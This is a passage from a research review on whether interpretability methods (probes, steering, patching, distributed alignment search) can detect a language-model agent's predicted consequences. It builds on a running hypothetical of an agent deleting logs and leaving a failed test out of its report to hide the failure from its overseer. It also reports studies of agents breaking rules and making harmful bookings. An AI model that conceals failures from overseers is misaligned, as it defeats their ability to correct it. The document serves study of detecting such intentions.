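Only 14 of the 682 changes of preference coincided with one of the model's reports about the grid becoming correct or incorrect. But the reports covered only nearby walls, the key and the door, so the model's belief about which route was shorter could have changed without changing any of them. The result therefore does not show that beliefs had little to do with the choice.

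### Changing the text and changing the activations

The researchers then tried to change the model's move. In one experiment, they gave the model the grid from one decision and the start of its reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they included. It gave the move it had originally chosen for that grid about 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning rarely helped.

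The transplants show that the action follows the text, but not which part of the text it follows. A passage from another decision describes a different position, contains reasoning about a different route and may name a different move. Any of these differences could change the action.

Edits to activations had much weaker effects. The researchers edited the activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, just before the forced answer.

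| Edit | Model switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a steering direction for that move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part of the activations with those from another decision | 0% |
| Replace all the activations over the 12 tokens | 20.8% |

The full replacement changed the model's move in 25.0% of cases. About five in six of those changes were to the intended move, whereas random changes would produce it one time in three, so the replacement did more than disturb the model. Skipping a single component of the network, which isn't designed to produce any particular move, changed the move in up to 29.2% of cases.

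### Why the edits might have failed

The researchers may have edited the wrong site. They chose these tokens because a probe there could decode how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. That measure doesn't distinguish a strong preference for left from a strong preference for right. The edits also left the earlier reasoning text unchanged (median length 1,480 tokens), so the network could still attend to any sentence there that named the original move.

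Another possibility is that most of the edits were too narrow. Patching experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lend support to this. The researchers moved the agent or the goal to create a second grid with a different correct move, then patched activations from one run into the other. In 456 attempts at a single layer, the model's move never changed, even when they patched the grid tokens. Patching every layer at once did change the move, but only when they patched the grid tokens or the token just before the answer.

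However, the successful patches were too broad to reveal much about a prediction. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, and patching every layer just before the answer is close to copying the answer. Patching more than one layer but fewer than all of them might change the information the model uses to choose a move without setting the move directly, but nobody has found such an edit in this model.

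Alternatively, the agent may not use the information that the probes read. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such information epiphenomenal. The failed edits are consistent with this, but they would also have failed if the agent did use the information and the edits missed it.

Further experiments could separate these explanations. If the same kind of edit works at other tokens or layers, the original site was wrong. If the edit begins to work at the original site when the experimenter adds more directions, layers and tokens, the original edit was too narrow. To test whether the information is unused, the experimenter can check the edit as in the log example, by asking the model where the goal is. If the answer changes but the move does not, the model probably chose its move without that information or used a separate copy.

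An edit already known to work on the same model would also help, by confirming that the method can succeed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* notes that no such steering direction is known for gpt-oss-20b.

Even if these edits had worked, they would not have been a consequence-intervention test, because they did not change what the model expected a particular move to do. The patches changed where the agent or the goal was, and the steering pushed directly towards a move. A grid is well suited to such a test because questions about the result of each move already exist. An experimenter could make the network predict that moving left will hit a wall, check that its answer about moving left changes while its answers about other moves do not, and then see whether it still moves left.

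### Tool calls are easier to change

Steering worked much better on a simpler choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether reasoning models decide on a tool call before or after they think about it. They tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two collections of requests, When2Call and BFCL, in which only some requests called for a tool.

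Probes predicted from activations whether the model would call a tool, before it had written any reasoning. Their scores are AUROCs, the probability that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.95 in three. The probes' accuracy dipped early in the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end.

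The researchers built a steering direction by comparing the activations before reasoning for requests that led to a tool call with those for requests that did not. They tested adding and subtracting this direction on 100 new cases each. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the greatest strength they tried.

| | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B, When2Call** | 49% | 62% |
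| **Qwen3-4B, BFCL** | 26% | 53% |
| **GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call** | 11% | 21% |
| **GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL** | 58% | 79% |

Steering along a direction for an unrelated true-or-false decision changed nothing, so general disturbance does not explain these results. The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. When steered, it reasoned that the right action was to set the volume to 100, and did so.

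The early probe results need more caution, because whether a request needs a tool is often clear from the request itself, and Esakkiraja and colleagues do not compare their probes with a classifier that sees only the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes this comparison for a model that reasons about whether to intervene. The probe scored 0.664 before the model reasoned, barely above the 0.631 of a text-only predictor, and 0.976 afterward. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, likewise found that early probes were weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped the models most. Early decisions therefore seem common on easy questions, but not universal.

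### Why a decision is easier to edit than a predicted state

A decision to call a tool means much the same thing in every request, so averaging over many requests can isolate a direction for it. A goal's position, however, has dozens of possible values, and what each implies for the next move depends on the walls and the agent's location. The linear probe's poor results suggest that the grid model does not store such information along simple directions.

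The decision to call a tool is also close to the output. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, so the first token of a reply that called a tool was a special marker. Patching one layer at the last token of the prompt produced the marker in every test case. In longer tasks with many tools, adding a direction found there induced a call on 70.0% of turns where the model would have replied in text, and removing it prevented 36.7% of calls. An edit like this only has to change the next token, whereas an edited prediction affects the action only if the rest of the network responds to it sensibly.

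The edit is also harder to interpret because it is so close to the output. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested probes at the point where a model was about to mention a wrong candidate answer in its reasoning. In one model, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, but a probe for the final answer scored 22.1%, close to chance. A signal that looks like a decision may therefore be preparation for the next word. In another model and task, however, the final answer was easier to read. This ambiguity is also less of a problem for probes that read activations before reasoning begins, when the tool call is still many tokens away.

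With only two options, any change of decision produces the intended one. Cox and colleagues point out that a model damaged enough to guess at random would change half of its answers to balanced yes-or-no questions. But the number of options cannot be the whole explanation, because Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, switched eight models to a chosen tool out of 15 in 56% to 78% of attempts. Their control was weaker for finer choices. They could not switch between sending an email and sending a message, and their attempts to set the value of a tool's argument failed. In the log example, this would be like being able to make an agent delete a file but not choose which one.

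The two sets of experiments also differed in how long the edits lasted. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered while the model read the request and throughout its reasoning, so the steering could change the reasoning text, which the transplants showed strongly influences the decision. The grid researchers made their edits at a few tokens, after the model had written the text. The edited models differed too. Esakkiraja and colleagues probed gpt-oss-20b but did not steer it, because its architecture would have required another technique. To find out how much of the effect passes through the text, an experimenter could give steered reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model and see whether it makes the same decision.

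For the agent that deletes a log, a direction for "delete" would probably be the easiest thing to find and edit. But removing it might prevent the deletion whatever the agent's motive. No experiment on these models has yet edited the consequences an agent expects from each command.

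## How a prediction becomes spread over features, tokens and steps

If the agent still deletes the log after its expectation of concealment has been edited, the edit may have changed only part of a prediction that is spread over features, tokens, steps or saved text. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from simpler behaviour, such as choosing a name, judging a statement or refusing a request. None of the studies below measured how an agent's prediction of consequences is distributed, so applying their findings to such predictions is an inference.

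### Several features for one outcome

A network may represent the overseer's ignorance by combining several features, such as one for the log being gone, one for there being no other copy, and one for the overseer relying on logs. Suppose these add 2, 2 and 1 to a total, and the agent deletes the log whenever the total is at least 3. Removing any one feature leaves a total of at least 3, so the agent still deletes the log, but removing any two prevents the deletion. An experimenter who removed the features one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. The rhyme features, one for a vowel and one for a final consonant, are a measured example of such a split.

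Researchers have studied refusal of harmful requests more closely in this respect than any other behaviour, and they disagree about how many directions control it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) contrasts studies that controlled refusal with a single direction and studies that found several independent ones. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in models that reason before answering than in ordinary chat models.

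A partial edit can also change the form of a behaviour without changing its purpose. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B into components. The unedited model formally refused every harmful request in one set. When one component was removed in a late layer, the model formally refused 75% of the requests, changed the subject in 15%, and did neither in 10%. By analogy, an edited agent might keep the log but leave the failure out of its report. An experimenter who counted only deletions would think the agent had stopped hiding the failure.

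Features can also overlap. Suppose the directions for concealment and for free disk space have a cosine of 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Ablating the concealment direction then also removes 0.6², or 36%, of the signal along the free-space direction. If the agent stops deleting the log, the experimenter cannot tell whether losing the concealment signal or part of the free-space signal was responsible.

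### Backups and counterweights

When one component of a network is removed, others often make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examined it in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads help to write the name, but removing them reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from an original 2.57 logits (the scores from which the model computes probabilities), because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing them individually.

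Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that an output can seem to be repaired without the backups that, on this account, stay dormant until something fails. Some components constantly oppose a signal. When an experimenter weakens the signal, their opposition weakens too, so the output falls by less than expected.

Their main experiments used four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons by degrees and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$. Within the normal range of the signal, it roughly followed a straight line:

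$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the original signal, 0 for a neutral signal, and −1 for the signal from the opposite statement. The first term is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would produce a flat line followed by a rise. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers had selected components linked to words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. But in GPT-2 small, on the same kind of name task that Gong and colleagues used, seven of the ten heads they could test fit the line, and all seven were counterweights.

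Under either account, an experimenter who edits the prediction may underestimate how much the action depended on it. The experimenter may be able to detect counterweights beforehand, because they are already active in the unedited network, but a dormant backup may look irrelevant until the main component is removed.

The work on counterweights also shows that setting a feature to zero can strengthen the expectation it was meant to erase. Suppose a feature has the value 2 when the agent expects the overseer to miss the failure and 8 when it expects the overseer to see it, so the neutral value is the midpoint, 5. Setting the feature to zero moves it further from 8, which raises $\lambda$ from 1 to $2(5-0)/6 \approx 1.67$ and strengthens the expectation of concealment. Patching in the 8 from a run where the server copies its logs would avoid this.

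How much of the loss a network restores seems to depend on its size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed enough name-retrieving heads from each Pythia model to cause a direct loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest, with 12 billion, ended about 0.38 below its original score. Most of the repair in the small model came from the release of counterweights, which were much weaker in the large one. If the trend continues, self-repair may be a minor problem in the far larger models behind today's agents, but these results cover only one simple task.

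### Tokens that recover what an edit removed

An edit at one token doesn't change the earlier tokens, and later tokens can still attend to them. If the engineer's request, the directory listing and the agent's reasoning all imply that nobody else has a copy of the log, the network can rebuild the prediction from any of them.

Information also moves between tokens as it passes through the layers, as the rhyme did in reaching the line break. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) gave models text with missing, replaced or misspelled words, then patched in activations from the undamaged version. In a ten-layer network trained on number sequences, patching a damaged position in the first layer affected the answer about 20 times as much as patching an undamaged one. A few layers later, patching the undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all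 of the effect came from patching the final position. Language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift.

The experiment damaged the input, not the activations, so it is only indirect evidence for the test. It suggests that editing activations at the tokens naming the log file might work in an early layer but fail in a later one, because the information has already moved to other tokens.

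Editing every new token may not be enough either. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain ordinary topics and steered every token of the reply towards an unrelated concept. In 3.8% of replies, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. It never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Four smaller models recovered this way less than 1% of the time. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed any silent recovery.

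The model resists steering partly by rereading its own text. An unsteered copy given an off-topic opening corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded, so off-topic text can prompt a correction even when the activations are undisturbed. After a correction, however, recent on-topic text explained only about half of the improvement in the steered model's answers, so something else also helped it resist.

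An instruction to stop and get back on track raised the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%. Agents often work under instructions to check what they have done, so edits to them might not last as long. But a false expectation about an overseer would conflict with the transcript less visibly than an obvious mistake like a reply about the wrong subject, and nobody has measured how often an agent would correct it.

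### A prediction recomputed at every step

*Divergent Paths* (2026) models each of an agent's actions as depending on the original instruction and on all earlier actions and observations. An agent built this way does not need to carry a prediction forward, because at step 60 it can reread the transcript and work out again what the overseer will know. An edit at step 12 affects step 60 only if it changed something in the transcript, or if the system reuses stored activations from the earlier tokens.

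The agent may also fail to put the prediction together at the step where it matters. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built office tasks in which an agent can recognise the harm only by combining facts from different screens. In one, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. According to her record, she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, but the session page describes a 40 °C hot tub. General-purpose agents built on open-weight and flagship models completed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, they did so in 1.1% to 22.0% of runs. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs, though several also left much of the harmless work unfinished.

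The researchers then paused one of the agents on the final review page and asked it whether to go ahead. It answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the person's record was on the current screen, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the fact earlier in an email. The harness kept only the two previous screenshots, so in many runs the email was probably no longer in the model's input. When models saw all the relevant pages together and could reason, they answered "stop" in 90% to 97% of harmful tasks.

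A probe trained on those answers could therefore learn to read a prediction that the agent rarely forms while it works. Without written reasoning, one agent did not mention the decisive fact in 98.8% of its harmful runs. With written reasoning, a later version stated the conflict in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs and made the booking anyway. That version foresaw the harm, but nothing suggests that it acted to cause it.

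### Five chances to commit a harmful act

An edit at a single step is hard to evaluate when the agent has other chances to act, even if the edit works perfectly. Suppose an agent has five chances in a run to commit a harmful act and takes each independently with probability 0.6. It commits the act at least once in $1 - 0.4^5$, or 99.0%, of runs. If an edit completely blocks the act at one step, the agent still commits it in $1 - 0.4^4$, or 97.4%, of runs.

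The experimenter needs roughly 1,170 runs with the edit and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Counting acts only at the edited step takes far fewer runs. The rate there falls from 60% to zero, and about ten runs per condition would usually reveal that drop.

Blocking the act at all five steps prevents it entirely. If a weaker edit halves the probability of the act at each step, from 0.6 to 0.3, the agent still acts at least once in $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83.2%, of runs.

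These figures assume that the chances are independent. Two other patterns give the same 60% rate at every step. In the first, something at the start of the run determines whether the agent acts, so it acts at all five steps in 60% of runs and at none in the rest. In the second, each act leads to the next. The agent acts at the first step with probability 0.6, and at each later step only if it acted at the one before. The table shows the share of runs with at least one harmful act.

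| Edit | Independent chances | Settled at the start | Each act leads to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 99.0% | 60% | 60% |
| **Block the first step** | 97.4% | 60% | 0% |
| **Block all five steps** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Halve the tendency at every step** | 83.2% | 58.1% | 30% |

Without an edit, the last two patterns produce identical records, but blocking the first step leaves the total unchanged in one and eliminates the harm in the other. An agent might also try harder after a failure. If blocking its first chance to act raised the probability of acting at each of the remaining four to 0.8, the agent would act in 99.8% of runs, more often than without the edit.

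Real agents do not make mistakes independently. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long series of numbers to look up and add to a running total. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would have an even chance of finishing about 69 steps without an error. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but without written reasoning its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 steps. When the researchers inserted errors into the models' histories, even the larger models made more errors afterwards, although models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in failed agent runs, 58% of the mistakes in the first third were new rather than consequences of earlier ones, compared with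 39% in the last third.

These studies counted errors, so they don't show whether one harmful act leads to another in the same way. An experimenter can test this by blocking an early act and recording what the agent does at each later step, as well as the total number of harmful acts.

### Predictions held outside the network

An agent's actions can depend as much on the text its harness keeps as on its activations. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether rules from early in a task, such as a rule against emailing anyone outside the company, survive when a harness summarises the transcript. All seven models obeyed the rules when they had the full history, but broke them in 30% of runs after a summary. In a check on five of the models, which also included runs with hostile text, the models broke the rule in 38% of cases where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary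 had kept it.

Chen also had some models work from summaries written by other models. One model, GLM-5.1, broke a rule in 7% of runs with its own summary and in 53% with one by DeepSeek-V4. In a separate test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule, and in none after Chen put it back. The information controlling the action was in the text, and whether it stayed there depended on another model.

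These were rules, but a summary could keep or lose a prediction such as "the overseer rarely opens this directory" in the same way. If the summary keeps the sentence, the agent rereads it at every step, so an edit to one step's activations will not last. If the summary loses it, the agent may still follow the plan it once supported. Suppose the agent works out at step 12 that a short report would keep the overseer ignorant, and writes only "leave test results out of the report" in a file. At step 140 it can follow this note without predicting anything about the overseer. Editing its activations at step 140 would then show no dependence on concealment, even though concealment was the reason for the plan.

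Code can separate an action from its reason even further. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists executable code, graphs and running text among the forms that an agent's plan can take. A script that deletes logs every night keeps doing so even when the network is computing nothing. If the agent predicted the consequences, it did so when it wrote the script.

A similar difficulty arises when one agent makes the prediction and another acts. One agent may predict that deleting the log will hide the failure and tell a second agent to delete it. The second may act only because it was told to, so editing its expectations about the overseer would not change its action. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes how flawed intermediate outputs re-enter an agent's context and distort its later decisions. That makes these cases plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often notes,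 files or messages carry a predicted consequence.

### The cost of joint edits

If several components may share a prediction, an experimenter can edit them together, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Twelve candidates have $2^{12} - 1 = 4{,}095$ non-empty subsets. At 1,170 runs each, testing every subset would take about 4.8 million runs. If the experimenter can also edit each component at any of five steps, there are 60 component-step pairs and more than $10^{18}$ subsets of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had to restrict its search for this reason even in small networks that compute logic gates.

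Editing all twelve components at once is a sensible start. If the edits took effect and the agent still acts, the experimenter can stop looking among these twelve. If the agent no longer acts, the experimenter still has to find out which components matter, because such a broad edit may have damaged something unrelated. This is a search over sets of components, whereas the minimality condition in the definition of intention concerns sets of outcomes.

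One shortcut is to remove components in groups, since four groups of three have only 15 non-empty subsets. This assumes that the members of a group push the action in the same direction. If a group contains two components that offset each other, removing them together may have little effect and hide the importance of both.

Another method, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), relies on hierarchy, the assumption that if a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it matter too. The researchers remove random subsets of a model's input, train decision trees to predict the results, and read the important combinations from the trees. In the two tasks where they checked the assumption, more than 80% of the next-smaller combinations within the strongest ones also mattered. *ProxySPEX* needed about a tenth as many runs as *SPEX* (2025), an earlier method that assumes only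 that few combinations matter. Butler and colleagues also applied *ProxySPEX* to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

This approach fails when redundancy is extreme. If any one of twelve components can sustain the action, the experimenter must remove all twelve to stop it. A procedure that keeps or removes each component at random would remove all twelve about once in 4,096 attempts. In every other attempt the action would continue, so no component would appear to matter.

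Pruning takes even less compute. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) works backwards from a network's output and removes connections the network can do without, leaving a small part that can produce the behaviour. But if two components carry the same prediction, pruning can remove either one as long as the other remains. Editing only the remaining component in the full network would then leave the other copy of the prediction unchanged.

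Attribution estimates each component's influence from the intact network, often by calculating how the output would respond to a small change. The experimenter might then test only the seven possible combinations of the top three candidates. This assumes that components that matter after an edit already matter before it. That assumption was poor for the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The best attribution method Gong and colleagues tried identified these heads with an AUROC of 0.665, where 0.5 is chance.

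Their alternative measures the effect of removing each candidate, first with the main components in place and then with them gone, and looks for candidates whose removal has a larger effect in the second case. It had an AUROC of 0.941. With three known components and nine candidates, it needs 20 measurements. However, the experimenter must already know the main components. If two backups can each replace the other, removing either one may still have no effect, so this method could miss both.

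### Harm that no step predicts

All of these searches assume a prediction exists somewhere. In the two-hundred-step task, the agent might shorten the log retention to save space, move the test output to tidy a directory, and leave the failure out of the report so that it fits on one page. The overseer ends up knowing as little as if the agent had planned this, but the agent doesn't predict that result at any step, and there may be no intention to find.

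A prediction can instead have a weak influence at many steps. Suppose the expectation of concealment raises the probability of each of the three acts from 0.55 to 0.6, and the acts are otherwise independent. All three then occur in 21.6% of runs, up from 16.6%. Detecting the change at a single step would require about 1,530 runs per condition. Editing all three steps and counting the runs that contain all three acts would still require about 980, so finding no effect in a hundred runs does not show that the prediction is absent.

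Testing the local reasons would be more informative. If the agent stops shortening the log period once it expects no saving in space, stops moving files once the directory is tidy, and includes the failure once the report has room, those reasons account for what it did. If it instead keeps acting the same way and finds a new reason each time, a common purpose becomes more likely.

Agents seem to cause harm without planning it often enough to take seriously. *The Horizon Gap* warns that unattended systems "accumulate risk that no single step reveals". *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that commit to sub-plans which look reasonable locally but ruin the task as a whole. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) judged coding agents by the state of the workspace after a whole run, and even the best of 13 models had a harmful-violation rate above 54%. That rate counts damage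 whether or not the agent foresaw it. Some of the tasks involve no attacker, and the agent may simply delete more than it needs to.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently or erratically. They ran models on the same tasks many times and split the errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

A model's error can be divided into bias, which stays the same across repeated attempts, and variance, which changes between them. The share due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on the same programming task, longer runs scored about as well as shorter ones but failed less consistently. The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

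That is some reason to expect that many long, harmful trajectories have no single predicted outcome behind them. But the tasks were mostly exams and programming problems, and an agent could also produce variance by forming a different harmful intention in each run. Even if the outcome is erratic across repeated runs, the agent may have predicted it in the run that did the damage.

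## Methods for reading and editing a spread-out prediction

An agent may represent its prediction that the overseer will miss the failed test as a pattern across hundreds of numbers, each of which also helps to represent other things. Editing those numbers one at a time would then achieve little. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns where such a pattern lies.

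### Swapping one variable between two runs

DAS relies on causal abstraction, a theory of when a complicated system works the same way as a simple one. The experimenter proposes a small causal model, such as "work out whether the overseer will find out, then choose a command". The network implements this model if changing a variable in the model always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

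To check this, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and patches part of the source run's activations into the base run. They then make the corresponding swap in the small model and compare the two models' outputs. The proportion of swaps for which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy. If the hypothesis predicts no change for half of the swaps, an edit that does nothing will score 50%.

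Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both true (1). One internal unit computes $0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and the other $0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and the network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. In their example, only $x_2$ is true in the base input, while both are true in the source input. Swapping in the source's value of $x_1$ should therefore change the output to "true". But patching the first unit gives a sum of 1.54, so the output stays "false", and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent $x_1$ separately. Rotating the pair of units by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, so the output becomes "true".

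In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it by making repeated small adjustments while the network's weights stay fixed. The edit is

$$\hat{h} = R^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

where $R$ is the rotation, $I$ leaves every coordinate as it is, and $D$ selects the rotated coordinates to swap. The experimenter originally had to find the number of coordinates by trial and error, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this too.

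Geiger and colleagues achieved 100% accuracy on two tasks. In one, a network received two pairs of objects and had to determine whether both pairs matched or both differed. In the other, a language model had to determine whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". In the second task, however, the apparent representation of the relation between the words was actually two separate representations, one for each word. An agent might similarly store the facts that it is deleting the log and that there is no other copy, without combining them into a prediction about the overseer. Swapping both facts could change its command just as swapping a prediction would.

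### Setting up the log example

For the concealing agent, the small model needs two variables: whether deleting the log will keep the failure hidden, and whether compressing it will. The hypothesis is that the agent deletes the log only if deleting will keep the failure hidden and compressing won't. The base is the original task, and the source is a version where the server copies every log to the overseer's machine, so deletion no longer hides the failure. Swapping the first variable's value from the source into the base should make the agent compress the log.

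The usual training procedure would be a poor choice here because it adjusts the rotation until the swap produces the output the hypothesis predicts. It would therefore reward any edit that stops the deletion, even one unrelated to the overseer. It would also get little training signal from a tidy agent, which deletes the log in both versions of the task.

A safer design would train the rotation on the agent's predictions and test it on the agent's actions. The experimenter copies each run and, in one copy, asks the agent whether the overseer would learn of the failure if the agent deleted the log. Training adjusts the rotation until a swap changes this answer correctly. The experimenter then freezes the rotation, makes the same swap in a copy without the question, and records the agent's command. The swap must be at a token before the copies diverge, so that both the answer and the command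 can depend on it.

The source runs should also vary how the overseer finds out. In some, a colleague might forward the log, and in others a monitoring program might raise an alarm. If the swap works regardless of which source run it comes from, the subspace (the set of swapped coordinates) more likely carries a prediction about the overseer than a fact about copied files.

DAS handles a prediction that is spread over many numbers at one token and layer. The edits in the grid world may have failed because they covered too few directions, and DAS might help in that case. A prediction spread over several tokens or steps would need a learned swap at each one. The experiments so far have also used short, self-contained inputs rather than agent trajectories.

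### Mappings that fit too much

A rotation can combine activations only in simple ways, and a network may store information in more complicated ones. More flexible mappings could find that information, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the mapping, any small model matches any network that gives the same answers on ordinary inputs, so a match is no longer evidence for the hypothesis. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that some set of activations in each layer can produce any given output. A flexible enough mapping can then recover the inputs from the activations and supply whatever activations produce the predicted answer, even if the network doesn't do the computation that the hypothesis attributes to it.

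The researchers showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model must name the person who receives something. Flexible mappings reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, while a linear mapping improved roughly in line with the model's performance.

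One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although there were examples in small networks. However, a linear probe read the grid-world agent's map much less accurately than a small neural network did, which is a reason for caution. Another reply is to test mappings on unfamiliar material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with a different set, its accuracy was low.

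*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can mislead too, because a mapping can join a direction that carries information to an unrelated direction that controls the output. For example, suppose one number in the tidy agent's activations is 3 when the agent expects the overseer to miss the failure and −3 when it expects the overseer to see it, but nothing later in the network uses this number. A second number is 1 in both cases, and the agent deletes the log whenever this second number is positive.

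| | Unused prediction | Push towards deletion | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original task** | 3 | 1 | Delete |
| **Task with copied logs** | −3 | 1 | Delete |
| **Original, with only the prediction swapped** | −3 | 1 | Delete |
| **Original, swapped along the diagonal between the two** | 0 | −2 | Compress |

The diagonal swap uses the difference in the prediction to change the push towards deletion. An experimenter who saw only the commands would wrongly conclude that the tidy agent had wanted to hide the failure. Testing on new servers might not reveal the mistake, because both numbers could behave the same way there.

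*Parasite Features* found real cases with linear mappings in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Training the rotation on the agent's answers should reduce this risk but may not eliminate it. The experimenter could also remove the part of the edit along a direction known to control deletion. In the example, the agent would then go back to deleting the log. If the agent does use the prediction, the rest of the edit should still affect the command through later layers.

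More than one explanation can get a perfect score. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for the finding that several algorithms can match the same network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions is not enough to establish where in the network each variable is. An experimenter should therefore fit both the tidy hypothesis and the concealing one, and look for swaps where the two hypotheses predict different commands.

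### Translating activations into text and back

DAS requires a hypothesis, and natural language autoencoders, the method used to detect the planned "rabbit" in Claude Opus 4.6, can suggest one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method. Each autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

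The researchers first trained both models on summaries of text snippets, because an untrained verbaliser wrote nonsense. They then trained the two together. The reconstructor learned to reduce its error, and the verbaliser learned by reinforcement to write descriptions that the reconstructor could use. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

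Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstructed one and $\bar{h}$ is the average. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Scores were about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and later rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still miss a fair amount of what the activations contain. The score also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true.

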